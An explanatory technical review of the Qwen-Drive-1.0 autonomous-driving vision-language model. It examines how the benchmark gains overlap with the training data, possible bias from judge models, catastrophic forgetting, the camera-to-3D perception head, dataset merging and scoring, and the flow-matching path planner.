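The team trained the model on the training portions of LingoQA, SURDS and WaymoQA. This is normal practice, but it means the model had already seen the kinds of question used to test it. For example, WaymoQA's training and test questions come from the same 62 templates.

These three benchmarks account for the entire rise in the driving average, which combines six scores. The four scores from LingoQA, SURDS and WaymoQA rose by a total of 36.2 points, while VLADBench and Ego3D accuracy together fell by 0.7, for a net rise of 35.5. The gains are concentrated in datasets the model had trained on, though they do cover several complementary skills, as the team says.

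Qwen-Drive gained most on SURDS, and earlier work shows that training on SURDS questions can raise the score sharply. Guo and colleagues tested a general model with three billion parameters, which at first scored 13.48, close to the 12.22 from random guessing. Ordinary training on SURDS questions with worked solutions raised its score to 26.94, and reinforcement learning raised it to 40.80. Qwen-Drive probably saw at most about 8,200 different SURDS questions, since the team sampled roughly a fifth of each public dataset after filtering. Its gain may still reflect real learning, because the test pictures were new, but it doesn't show that the skill carries over to other kinds of question.

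VLADBench is a better check on that, although it isn't fully independent. Its pictures come from twelve public datasets, at least four of which (LingoQA, DRAMA, CODA and nuScenes) also supplied scenes for Qwen-Drive's training data. The model gained only 1.14 points on VLADBench.

The team's best evidence of transfer is its in-house test. The score rose from 59 to 71, although the team says the training data contained nothing comparable. The scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests the test has 200 questions, so the model would have answered about 24 more correctly. That is a substantial gain, but outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the test.

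### The jump in causal reasoning

Qwen-Drive's largest gain over Qwen3.5-4B, by far, is on PAI-AV-CoC, where the score rose from 2.58% to 41.26%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 349 questions, with Qwen3.5-4B getting 9 fully right and Qwen-Drive 144. Qwen-Drive named the right key objects in 65.33% of cases and the right decision in 55.59%.

Qwen-Drive-1.0 had trained on many examples of this exact task. The team's planning explanations use the same format, and many of them come from PAI-AV. The other models had to infer from a short prompt what kind of sentence the judge would accept. They could describe the scene sensibly and still fail by mentioning the wrong objects or stating no clear decision.

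The base model's other results suggest that this happened often. Qwen3.5-4B got the decision right in 9.17% of the PAI-AV-CoC questions but scored 59% on the in-house decision test. The roads and the question formats differ between the tests, but a model that understands traffic well enough to score 59% on one is unlikely to understand almost nothing in the other.

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-1.5 on a large collection of causal explanations, yet it scored 3.44. The Qwen team warns against taking this as evidence of weak causal reasoning, since Alpamayo may have misunderstood the instructions or needed its input in a different form. The same caution applies to the other low scores, including the base model's. The team still concludes from the margins that causal grounding is weak in both general-purpose and driving models. The results support a narrower conclusion, that training on causal explanations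 taught Qwen-Drive to produce them and to match the reference far more often.

### Qwen models as judges

Qwen models score the answers on both LingoQA and PAI-AV-CoC. Each benchmark uses the same scorer for every model tested, but the scores could still be biased, because a language model may rate answers higher when their style is close to its own. Qwen3.5-Plus, which scores PAI-AV-CoC, also rewrote the public training answers that Qwen-Drive learned from.

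The Qwen-Drive team says it dropped Lingo-Judge for being lenient and inconsistent across scenarios. Marcu and colleagues had found it reliable: across 17 models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. It also agreed with people on 95% of held-out answers, while GPT-4 agreed on 90.6%. The two teams could both be right, because a judge that gave every model ten extra points would still rank them in the right order, and Lingo-Judge was trained on answers from much older models.

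Qwen-Drive scores 79.4 under the official judge, 1.6 points higher than under Qwen-Plus, so using Qwen-Plus didn't inflate its score. But the team gives no scores from the official judge for the other models, so it's unclear whether Qwen-Drive's 7.4-point lead over Qwen3.5-4B would hold under that judge. For PAI-AV-CoC, there is no second judge to compare with.

### Answers that the scoring program could not read

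Some rivals lost points because the team counted a model's score on a test as zero in the averages when its answers were in an invalid or unreadable form. InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-Embodied-7B have no valid score on PAI-AV-CoC.

Other models have scores too low to be explained mainly by misreading the road. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 3.10 on SURDS, well below random guessing. When a VLADBench question asked which lane the car was in, it returned a camera name and a pair of coordinates instead of one of the seven options. Cosmos3-nano scored 65% on LingoQA but only 2% on the in-house test, which requires Chinese.

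The test settings may also have hurt some models. They made every model pick the most likely next word almost every time, with no penalty for repetition. This makes results easier to reproduce, but a model that writes long reasoning can get stuck in a loop. On the question about parked vehicles, MiMo-Embodied kept correcting itself for about 4,000 characters before it answered "three".

The team thinks a driving model should keep its ability to follow instructions, and a car's software does need output it can read. The zeros are therefore fair as a test of instruction following, but the averages understate how well the rivals understand traffic.

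### What the model forgot

Training on driving data alone can cause catastrophic forgetting because the loss doesn't penalize a decline in skills that the data don't exercise, such as reading charts. Stage 2 includes general-purpose examples so that the loss also penalizes this kind of decline.

The VLADBench study by Li and colleagues found that training on one-sided driving data improved some specialised skills but weakened performance on tasks that need broad knowledge. To see whether this had happened to Qwen-Drive, Alibaba's team compared it with Qwen3.5-4B on fourteen general benchmarks, one of them in two versions. Qwen-Drive averaged 66.41 on knowledge, reasoning and recognition, compared with 67.40 for Qwen3.5-4B, and 53.96 on spatial understanding and finding objects, compared with 52.99.

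The averages hide larger changes in both directions, as these examples show.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen-Drive SFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountQA | Counting objects | 35.86 | 31.74 | −4.12 |
| RefSpatial | Pointing to a described place | 54.51 | 50.78 | −3.73 |
| MMMU-Pro, standard | University-level questions with images | 64.86 | 62.72 | −2.14 |
| SimpleVQA | Factual knowledge about pictures | 47.84 | 46.12 | −1.72 |
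| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 86.90 | 86.40 | −0.50 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 76.34 | 78.95 | +2.61 |
| EmbSpatial | Spatial relations around a robot | 75.99 | 78.85 | +2.86 |
| ODinW13 | Finding named objects in varied pictures | 40.78 | 45.87 | +5.09 |

Ten of the fifteen scores fell, most of them only slightly, and five rose. The model got better at everyday scenes and at finding objects, and slightly worse at academic questions and facts, which is a plausible pattern given that its extra training was on street scenes. The spatial average rose only because of ODinW13, since the other four spatial scores barely changed on average.

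The model's clearest loss is in counting, where its score fell by more than a tenth. The team had dismissed exact counts as too fine-grained to test driving competence, so the driving tests it chose would be unlikely to reveal this decline.

The model card on Hugging Face claims "no evident catastrophic forgetting", which is fair for the abilities tested. The driving text doesn't seem to have caused the small overall loss. When the team trained a version on the text examples without the 3D scenes, its average over all the general tests rose from 62.60 to 63.18, compared with 62.26 when the 3D scenes were included. The driving average was also slightly higher without them, at 70.07. Differences this small could be due to chance in a single training run.

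The general tests all use images and mostly ask self-contained questions, so they give little indication of whether Qwen-Drive can still hold a long conversation or answer well without an image. A cockpit assistant would need to do both.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows how much general ability a driving model can lose. It is built on Cosmos-Reason2, whose 8B version scores 87.0 on OCRBench, but Alpamayo scores 3.2. Some of that gap must come from Alpamayo answering in the wrong format, as it did on the driving tests. But even if it still knows the answers, the gap means it can no longer serve as a general assistant. Qwen-Drive can still do most of the tasks that Qwen3.5-4B could.

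## How the model builds a 3D picture of the road from cameras

A camera records the direction that light comes from but not the distance it has travelled. A cyclist in a picture could be anywhere along a line running out from the lens. Qwen-Drive's perception head has to estimate how far away he is and combine the pictures from all the cameras into one layout of the car's surroundings. It uses pictures from a single moment, so it can't compare frames to see how things have moved.

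Each picture measures 896 × 512 pixels. The head also receives each camera's calibration (its position, direction and lens properties), which it can use to calculate where any point in space would appear in each picture.

### Spreading image features through space

The head takes two sets of features for every image. The early features come straight from the vision encoder and describe local appearance, such as the edge of a wheel. The late features come from the same image tokens after they have passed through all the VLM's layers. They carry more context, such as that the wheel belongs to a van blocking half the street.

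The model gets the geometry from the early features, using a method that Philion and Fidler (2020) proposed for camera-based driving in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*. For each cell of a picture's feature grid, a small network assigns a probability to each of a series of distances. Philion and Fidler used distances from 4 to 45 metres in one-metre steps. The model then spreads the cell's features along the line of sight in proportion to these probabilities. The features all land at one distance if its probability is 1, and spread evenly along the line if all distances are equally likely.

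Philion and Fidler start from the pictures and push features outwards. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* describes the same operation from the other end. The head divides the space around the car into small boxes called voxels. For the centre of each voxel, it calculates where that point would appear in each camera's picture and which distance step it falls into. The voxel's feature **v** is then a weighted sum over the *n* cameras that have the point in view:

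$$\mathbf{v} = \alpha_1\mathbf{f}_1 + \alpha_2\mathbf{f}_2 + \dots + \alpha_n\mathbf{f}_n$$

Here **f**<sub>i</sub> is the early feature where the point appears in camera *i*'s picture, and α<sub>i</sub> is the probability the network assigns there to the point's distance step.

In a simplified example where each feature has only two numbers, a voxel 12 metres ahead contains part of a cyclist. At the cyclist's position in the front camera's picture, the feature is (2, −1), and the network gives a probability of 0.1 to 11 metres, 0.7 to 12 metres and 0.2 to 13 metres. A second camera also covers the voxel, with a feature of (1, 0) and a probability of 0.5 for the voxel's distance from that camera. The voxel receives 0.7 × (2, −1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1.9, −0.7). The next voxel along the front camera's line of sight, at 13 metres, gets only 0.2 × (2, −1) = (0.4, −0.2) from that camera. A voxel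 behind the cyclist, at 20 metres, gets nothing from the front camera, so the later layers have to infer from context what is there.

The grid is coarse. If its cells match the VLM's likely token size of 32 × 32 pixels, each picture has 28 × 16 cells. For a camera with a 70-degree field of view, one cell would cover an area about 1.5 metres across at a distance of 30 metres.

The team trains the depth network without giving it correct distances. The network learns from errors in the boxes and the occupancy grid, which occur when a wrong distance puts the cyclist's features in the wrong voxels. This lets the team use scenes without depth measurements for each picture, but it doesn't require the distance probabilities themselves to be accurate, and the team measures only the final outputs.

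### Adding what the VLM has worked out

Next, the head flattens the 3D volume into one feature for each square of ground around the car. A network called a BEV transformer then refines these features over several layers. Each layer first combines information across the squares, then adds information from the late features from the pictures.

The team took this design from the BEVFormer family of detectors. As Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *BEVFormer v2*, the network finds the relevant part of a picture for each square by placing several points at different heights above the square, projecting them into the cameras and sampling the image features around where they land. Since the VLM's output has only one coarse resolution, Qwen-Drive's head first produces versions of it at several resolutions to sample from.

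*BEVFormer v2* also identifies a weakness in training such networks. The error in a predicted box passes back through the whole transformer to the image network and reaches only the few places in the pictures that the transformer sampled. An image network pretrained on ordinary photographs therefore gets little guidance on how to represent depth. Yang and colleagues add a second detector that predicts boxes directly from each picture, which gives the image network a much denser training signal.

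Qwen-Drive has no such second detector, but during Stage 2 errors reach the vision encoder both through the VLM and directly through the lifted early features. The direct route should provide a fairly dense signal because every voxel in view of a camera uses those features.

Qwen-Drive's finished layout stays in the perception head. In *Percept-WAM*, by contrast, perception tokens inside the VLM contain coordinates in metres and confidence values that later reasoning and planning can use.

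### Boxes, occupancy and a road map

Three branches turn the refined BEV features into outputs. The detection branch starts with a set of candidate objects, adjusts them over several layers, and either rejects each one or outputs it as a 3D box with a class. The map branch labels squares of ground, for example as crosswalk or road edge.

The occupancy branch needs height information, which is lost when the features are flattened into the BEV layout. It expands the BEV features back into a volume and merges them with the original voxel features, which retain height. A small 3D network then labels each voxel. This should help with objects that a flat map can't represent, such as a raised barrier or a load sticking out above a lorry's cab.

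Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{occ}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(2\,\mathcal{L}^{(l)}_{\text{focal}} + 0.75\,\mathcal{L}^{(l)}_{\ell_1}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{occ}} = 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{lov}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{lov}}$$

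The detection loss adds up the errors after each of the branch's *L* layers, so even the early layers learn to produce usable boxes.

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Focal | The right class, with most weight on cases the model still gets wrong |
| ℓ₁ | Box values, such as position and size, close to the labelled ones |
| Geo | Separating filled space from empty space across the scene |
| Sem | The same for each class, such as pedestrian or vehicle |
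| Lov (Lovász) | Overlap between the predicted and labelled regions of a class |

The focal term keeps the many easy voxels from outweighing the few that contain a pedestrian. An occupancy grid has 640,000 voxels, and a large share of them are empty air, which is easy to classify. With an ordinary logarithmic loss, a voxel whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.1 adds about 22 times as much to the loss as one at 0.9. With the usual setting of the focal loss, it adds about 1,770 times as much.

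Before computing the detection loss, the team matches each labelled object to exactly one predicted box. If the model puts two boxes on the same cyclist, one is left unmatched and counts as a false alarm. The losses are not weighted by danger, so missing a pedestrian 35 metres behind the car adds the same penalty as missing one directly in front.

### Making two datasets fit together

The 3D labels come from nuScenes, which provides 28,000 training frames from cars with six cameras, and OpenScene, which provides 607,000 from cars with eight. The team tested on the official nuScenes validation set of 6,000 frames and on 9,000 OpenScene frames from 16 recordings that it kept out of training.

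The two datasets use different categories, so the team chose the finest set of classes that both could support. Detection uses seven: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, traffic cone, barrier, construction-zone sign and generic object. Cars, lorries, buses, trailers and construction vehicles from nuScenes all become "vehicle", and motorcycles become "bicycle". The boxes still differ in size, but a display or another program can't use the class to distinguish a bus, which may be about to let out passengers, from other vehicles.

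The team calculates the loss for construction-zone signs only on OpenScene frames, because only OpenScene has labels for them. Treating the missing labels in nuScenes as evidence that there were no signs would have trained the head to ignore real signs in those images.

Occupancy uses the seven object classes plus driveable surface, background and empty. Pavements, grass, buildings and trees all count as background. The team filled two gaps using other labels:

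- OpenScene didn't mark driveable surfaces, so the team used the dataset's road maps to relabel ground voxels inside driveable areas.
- nuScenes had no occupancy labels for generic objects, so the team relabelled the filled voxels inside the 3D boxes of things such as bicycle racks and debris.

OpenScene also has voxels marked as unknown, and the team mapped these to "empty". This could teach the head to report free space where the labels contain no information.

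The team drew the road maps for both datasets with the same six classes: driveable surface, road line, road edge, crosswalk, walkway and background. Each map covers 30 metres in front of and behind the car and 15 metres to each side, divided into 15-centimetre squares.

The occupancy grids were harder to reconcile. Both have 200 × 200 × 16 voxels, but the nuScenes grid uses 0.4-metre voxels and extends 40 metres in each horizontal direction, while the OpenScene grid uses 0.5-metre voxels and extends 50 metres. As a result, voxel 150, counted from zero at the back, is centred 20.2 metres ahead in nuScenes and 25.25 metres ahead in OpenScene. Vertically, the nuScenes grid runs from −1 to 5.4 metres and the OpenScene grid from −4 to 4 metres. The laser scanner and the car share the same coordinates in OpenScene, but in nuScenes the scanner's origin is about 1.84 metres above the car's, so the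 head has to convert between the two coordinate systems.

To let one occupancy branch serve both datasets, the team resampled the head's features to match each dataset's own voxel grid. Each voxel in that grid gets a weighted average of the nearest features in the head's volume. Features can be averaged because they are lists of numbers. The team left the labels unchanged because converting them to a common grid would have caused errors, since a voxel halfway between "vehicle" and "empty" has no sensible average. Matching voxels by number would have taught the head that the same place was in two positions.

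### How the team scored the outputs

The main score for detection is mean average precision (mAP). It combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are right, with recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. A box counts as right if its centre is close enough to the object's centre on the ground, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A box 1.5 metres off counts as right only at the 2 and 4 metre limits.

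The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also considers how good the matched boxes are:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1, e_k)\bigr)\right]$$

The five errors *e*<sub>k</sub> concern position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a vehicle is parked. The merged labels contain no attributes, so the team says it set that error to zero for every method. Under the official formula, this would add ten points to every method's score. The results make this doubtful, because the weakest detector in the comparison would then have scored only 0.9 of the 40 points available for the other four errors. The team may instead have given no attribute points to any method. Either way, every method in the comparison is scored by the same rule, but the scores don't match the NDS in other papers.

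The team scores occupancy and map predictions by mean intersection over union (mIoU). If the label and the prediction each cover ten voxels and share five, the intersection is five and the union is fifteen, so the score is 33%. For occupancy, the team also reports RayIoU, which compares what simulated laser rays hit in the predicted and labelled grids.

### The head as a probe of the VLM

In Stage 1, the team froze the vision encoder and the VLM and trained only the head. This lets the new head learn before its errors start changing the VLM. It also makes the head a probe, a network that researchers train on a frozen model's features to find out what information they contain. If the head can locate a pedestrian, the frozen features must contain some information about the pedestrian's position.

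The table compares the head before and after the joint training of Stage 2.

| Test | Frozen VLM, head trained on nuScenes | Frozen VLM, head trained on both | After Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, boxes (mAP) | 35.60 | 33.49 | 43.95 |
| nuScenes, map (mIoU) | 55.55 | 51.15 | 60.99 |
| nuScenes, occupancy (mIoU) | 20.21 | 14.83 | 19.82 |
| OpenScene, boxes (mAP) | 16.14 | 40.57 | 43.45 |
| OpenScene, map (mIoU) | 40.45 | 66.34 | 71.27 |
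| OpenScene, occupancy (mIoU) | 11.50 | 20.13 | 19.84 |

On nuScenes, Stage 2 raised mAP by 10.46 points. The team says more training of the head can't explain this gain, because the head had already stopped improving. It concludes that an ordinary VLM's features link pictures to text well but don't directly expose the 3D structure needed for driving.

The frozen features still held useful 3D information. With them, the head trained on nuScenes reached 35.60 mAP, slightly more than the best detector in the comparison built on ResNet-50, an image network from 2016. On OpenScene, the frozen version's mAP was 93% of the Stage 2 result. An ordinary VLM seems to contain enough information to locate many road users roughly, and further training makes that information more precise or easier to extract.

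The change in training data may also explain part of the nuScenes gain. The team trained the frozen version on OpenScene and nuScenes, which together have 635,000 frames. Only about 4% of these are from nuScenes, so OpenScene probably dominated the training. Stage 2 used a smaller set of about 149,000 3D scenes, and the team doesn't say how many were from nuScenes. If it kept all 28,000 from nuScenes, their share rose to about 19%. That would favour the nuScenes scores, which improved most.

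Other studies disagree about how much geometry frozen models contain. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) compares VLMs, including Qwen3-VL, with models that generate video. The VLMs' features were better at separating objects such as a sofa and a door, but the depth maps recovered from them were blurred and captured only the coarse layout. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines the robot model GR00T and finds that much of the depth information is already missing after the vision encoder.

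*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) argues that frozen features already encode geometry and that models lose it when they turn those features into text. Light fine-tuning recovered the information without changing the architecture. These findings are compatible with Qwen-Drive's if "encoding geometry" covers different levels of detail. The paper tests for single quantities that describe a whole image, whereas a 3D detector has to place dozens of objects to within a metre or two.

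Qwen-Drive's VLM can express some 3D information as text. In an example in the appendix, it received one picture and the camera's lens data and wrote 3D boxes for three cars, with centres 8.56, 16.80 and 22.00 metres in front of the camera. The team reports no error figures for boxes written this way, so their accuracy can't be compared with that of the perception head.

A probe is most informative when it is small, because a large one can learn much of the task by itself. The model card describes the head as "deliberately kept simple", but its weights take up 0.5 GB, which is about 250 million parameters if they are stored with the same precision as the Planning Expert's. By contrast, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses plain linear and logistic regression to probe 14 frozen vision encoders, including one from a larger Qwen3.5 model. It also repeats the training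 1,000 times with shuffled labels to measure the score a probe could get by chance. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* varies the depth of its probe and finds that the ranking of the models stays stable. Zhou and colleagues report neither check, so it's hard to separate what the VLM already encoded from what the head learned.

The scores also can't show whether the information comes from the language model or the vision encoder, because the head uses both. A version of the head with only the early features would help answer this, but the team doesn't report one.

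### Comparison with dedicated detectors

The team compared Qwen-Drive with three camera-based detection designs from 2022 and 2023. BEVFormerV2 builds a bird's-eye view. PETR detects objects without a bird's-eye view by adding 3D position information to the image features, and PETRv2 can also draw a map of the road. For a fourth comparison, the team extended BEVFormerV2 to produce all three outputs and called this version BEVFormerV2\*.

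The team trained each design with ResNet-50 and again with the vision encoder from Qwen3.5-4B. Switching to the Qwen encoder raised mAP by 6.6 to 10.1 points. The team credits vision-language pretraining, but ResNet-50 is also much smaller and older, so the gain isn't due to pretraining alone. The table gives the nuScenes results with the Qwen encoder.

| Model | Boxes (mAP) | Boxes (modified NDS) | Map (mIoU) | Occupancy (mIoU) | Occupancy (RayIoU) |
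|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormerV2 | 40.78 | 39.78 | – | – | – |
| PETR | 37.61 | 34.37 | – | – | – |
| PETRv2 | 36.10 | 33.28 | 57.62 | – | – |
| BEVFormerV2\* | 41.94 | 36.46 | 47.76 | 25.72 | 43.89 |
| Qwen-Drive SFT | 43.95 | 42.83 | 60.99 | 19.82 | 37.02 |

Qwen-Drive has the best scores for detecting boxes and for maps. In detection, it leads BEVFormerV2\*, which uses the vision encoder without the language model, by only two mAP points, so most of the detection performance seems possible without the VLM's later layers. Its lead on maps is larger, at 3.4 points over PETRv2 and 13.2 over BEVFormerV2\*.

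The competing models were trained only on nuScenes, while Qwen-Drive was also trained on OpenScene, which has more than 20 times as many frames. It's unclear how much the extra data helped. Adding OpenScene lowered every nuScenes score when the VLM was frozen, but a model that can adjust all its weights may benefit more from extra data. Settling this would require a Stage 2 run on nuScenes alone, which the team doesn't report.

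The competitors are also weaker than the original systems. Yang and colleagues reported an NDS of 63.4 for BEVFormer v2 on the nuScenes test set, compared with 39.78 for the team's version. Their system combined several frames, which makes speed much easier to estimate, and their main results used images with more than twice as many pixels. The classes and scoring also differ. The single-frame rule is fair because it applies to every method in the team's comparison, including Qwen-Drive, but the results don't show how Qwen-Drive would compare with a detector that uses several frames and higher-resolution images.

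The team left out BEVFormerV2's Group-DETR decoder, along with "its associated 2D losses", and this could matter more. If these losses include the one from the second detector, which predicts boxes directly from each picture, the reproduction lacks the main idea of *BEVFormer v2*. Yang and colleagues considered that loss key to adapting image networks pretrained on ordinary pictures, and the Qwen encoder is one of these.

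### Why occupancy is the weak point

Qwen-Drive trails BEVFormerV2\* by 5.9 points in occupancy mIoU and 6.9 in RayIoU. Even the ResNet-50 version of BEVFormerV2\* does better, with 23.39 mIoU.

The team blames OpenScene's labels. People labelled the categories in nuScenes by hand, while an automated pipeline built OpenScene's occupancy labels by combining many laser scans. Small errors in the sensors or scan alignment leave artefacts, such as filled voxels floating above the road. This problem affects boxes and maps less.

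The results partly support this explanation. With the VLM frozen, adding OpenScene to the training data lowered nuScenes scores by 26.6% for occupancy, 5.9% for boxes and 7.9% for maps. Stage 2 then improved the box and map scores on OpenScene but left the occupancy scores there almost unchanged, as one would expect if the labels were limiting those scores.

But noisy labels can't explain the whole gap. The head trained only on nuScenes, without OpenScene's labels, still scored just 20.21 on occupancy, well below the 25.72 of BEVFormerV2\*. Its frozen features may have held it back, or its design may be worse at predicting occupancy. The missing nuScenes-only run of Stage 2 would also help show which.

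Noise also affects the test on OpenScene, because the validation labels come from the same pipeline. In one of the team's examples, the label has voxels floating above the road, but Qwen-Drive correctly predicts a clear surface, which the score would count as an error.

In the model card, the team goes further and says that the outputs reflect real 3D structure "rather than inheriting label noise". The example supports this for one scene, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the team's explanation of the occupancy scores. If noise in OpenScene's labels is the reason Qwen-Drive does poorly on nuScenes, the model must have learned some of that noise.

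### Cameras the head has never seen

Carmakers mount cameras in different numbers and places, so a perception system should ideally work on a new vehicle without being retrained from scratch. The team's versions of the competing detectors learn a set of values for each of nuScenes's six cameras, so they cannot run on OpenScene's eight. Qwen-Drive's head has no such values and relies on calibration, as *Lift, Splat, Shoot* did, so it can accept either arrangement.

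The head can process images from an unfamiliar camera layout, but interpreting them accurately is harder. The version trained on nuScenes with the VLM frozen lost more than half its score when tested on OpenScene, falling from 35.60 mAP on nuScenes to 16.14. The cameras may not explain the whole drop, because the locations and labelling also differed and the head had never learned construction-zone signs. Still, this is the only measured result for the head on a camera layout outside its training data.

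The finished model has trained on two camera arrangements and may transfer better to new ones. The team tested this on frames from Waymo's WOD-E2E, recorded with a ring of eight cameras, and NVIDIA's PAI-AV, recorded with six. They corrected the lens distortion and ran the model without further training. The resulting boxes looked plausible and agreed with the bird's-eye layouts, and the road surfaces and lane markings were coherent.

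Neither dataset has labels in the team's format, so there is no accuracy figure. A box can look right in a picture and still be several metres too near or too far, because a larger box farther away can look almost the same as a smaller one closer in. The VLM's text training also included scenes from both companies' cars, so the pictures weren't entirely new to it. Zhou and colleagues say the trial doesn't establish reliable 3D accuracy, and that measuring and improving it would take high-quality labels from the vehicle in question.

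## How the Planning Expert turns a scene into a path

The Planning Expert uses what the VLM has computed about the scene to turn a set of random numbers into a path in ten steps.

### The path and the inputs

Each of the 50 waypoints in the five-second path consists of a forward distance, a leftward distance and a heading, all relative to the car's current position and direction.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* divides forward distances by 165 metres, sideways distances by 25 metres and headings by 90 degrees, so the values for ordinary paths from all its datasets fall roughly between −1 and 1. A forward value of 1 means 165 metres, which a car covers in five seconds at an average of 119 km/h.

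The scales also affect which errors training penalises most. The main penalty is the square of the error in the scaled numbers, so a one-metre error sideways is penalised (165/25)², or about 44, times as much as a one-metre error forwards. The team doesn't discuss this effect, but it suits driving, because a one-metre error forwards often makes little difference, while the same error sideways can put the car in the next lane.

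For each plan, the VLM receives four pictures, taken half a second apart, from each of the front, front-left and front-right cameras. It also receives the vehicle's past path, a navigation command and sometimes reasoning about the plan. None of the cameras points backwards, so if the path moves into the left lane, the planner has no picture of a car coming up fast from behind in that lane.

The planner also receives some information directly. It combines an encoding of the past path with each waypoint it is working on. The navigation command and the car's current state, such as its speed and acceleration, adjust the numbers inside every layer through adaptive layer normalisation. Because the past path reaches the planner both directly and through the VLM, the planner can easily learn to continue it smoothly. But the planner may come to rely on the past path too much, as the VLM may have done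 when it wrote its path through the intersection as text.

### How the planner uses the VLM's keys and values

The planner gets its information about the pictures through attention. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The query represents what information would be useful to the token, the key represents what information the token offers, and the value carries that information. The layer compares one token's query **q** with the key **k**<sub>j</sub> of every available token, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values **v**<sub>j</sub>:

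$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *d* is the length of a key. Suppose the query for a waypoint two seconds ahead has a match score *s* of 2 with an image token showing a cyclist, and a score of 0 with each of two tokens showing sky. The cyclist's token then gets a weight of 0.79 and each sky token gets just under 0.11, so most of the information the waypoint takes from the image is about the cyclist.

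A language model normally stores the keys and values of its prompt so that it can reuse them when generating each new token. The Planning Expert also uses these stored keys and values.

The VLM has eight stores because only eight of its layers keep a key and a value for every token. Qwen lists 32 layers for the language part of Qwen3.5-4B, in eight groups of four. The first three layers in each group use linear attention, which keeps a running summary instead, and the fourth uses softmax attention, the kind in the formula above. The planner also has 32 layers, and each store serves four consecutive ones. If the order is the same in both networks, planner layers 1 to 4 use the store from the VLM's fourth layer, and planner layers 29 to 32 use the store from its last.

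Each planner layer combines the stored keys and values with those of its own 50 trajectory tokens, one per waypoint, and computes attention over all of them. Each waypoint's token can then use information from both the image of a parked van and the waypoints before and after its own. The twelve images come to roughly 4,300 tokens if they are widescreen and the VLM uses its likely patch size of 32 × 32 pixels.

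This arrangement saves a lot of computing because the VLM processes the scene once and the planner can run ten times on the same stored results. But the planner has to use keys and values that the VLM learned to compute while training to produce text, which may not be the best for planning.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, examined this problem in NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, whose planner also uses the keys and values of a VLM. They estimated separately how much each part of the VLM mattered for writing the reasoning and for generating the path. The two rankings largely agreed in the first 22 of the 36 layers, then diverged. In the late layers, the reasoning depended mainly on text tokens, while the path still depended on images and past motion as well. If Qwen's VLM is similar, taking keys and values from eight depths is safer than relying on the last layer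 alone, where much of the computation goes toward choosing the next word.

### Flow matching and the straight path from noise

A street scene often allows several good paths. A driver behind a van that blocks half the road could wait for an oncoming cyclist or pass the van before the cyclist arrives. If a network were trained to predict a single path with the least squared error, its best prediction would be the average of the two, in which the car creeps into the gap. A generator that starts from random noise can avoid this, since different noise can lead to different paths.

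The Planning Expert learns to do this by flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced as a general way to train generators. Let τ<sub>1</sub> be the recorded path, as 150 scaled numbers, and τ<sub>0</sub> be 150 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training mixes the two in proportions set by a number *t* between 0 and 1:

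$$\tau_t = (1-t)\,\tau_0 + t\,\tau_1$$

At *t* = 0 this is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the recorded path. In between, every number changes at a constant rate, τ<sub>1</sub> − τ<sub>0</sub>, called the flow velocity. The flow velocity is unrelated to the car's speed, and *t* doesn't measure driving time. All 50 waypoints, from 0.1 to 5 seconds ahead, have the same *t* and change together.

Many flow-matching models predict the velocity. Qwen's planner receives τ<sub>t</sub>, *t* and the information about the scene, and predicts the endpoint, which is the clean path τ<sub>1</sub>. The velocity follows from a short calculation. Subtracting τ<sub>t</sub> from τ<sub>1</sub> gives

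$$\tau_1 - \tau_t = (1-t)(\tau_1 - \tau_0)$$

so dividing the remaining distance by 1 − *t* recovers the velocity. *Multisample Flow Matching* (2023) gives the same two forms. With the predicted endpoint τ̂<sub>1</sub> in place of the true one, the planner's implied velocity is

$$v = \frac{\hat\tau_1 - \tau_t}{1-t}$$

The main training loss is the squared difference between this velocity and the true one. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, show that such a loss is the squared error of the endpoint with a weight that depends on *t*:

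$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fm}} = \|v - (\tau_1 - \tau_0)\|^2 = \frac{\|\hat\tau_1 - \tau_1\|^2}{(1-t)^2}$$

The weight is 1 at *t* = 0, 4 at *t* = 0.5 and 100 at *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0.99 it would be 10,000, and a few nearly clean examples would outweigh the rest. To prevent this, the team draws *t* from Beta(1.5, 1), a distribution that favours high values, and replaces anything above 0.9 with 0.9. By the formula for that distribution, this happens in about 15% of draws. The planner is therefore often trained at exactly 0.9, which is also where it makes its last prediction when it generates a path.

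### One coordinate through the ten steps

To generate a path, the planner starts with 150 random numbers at *t* = 0 and takes ten equal steps to *t* = 1. At each step, it predicts the endpoint, calculates the velocity and changes each number by a tenth of its velocity. This is the Euler method, the simplest way to follow a changing velocity.

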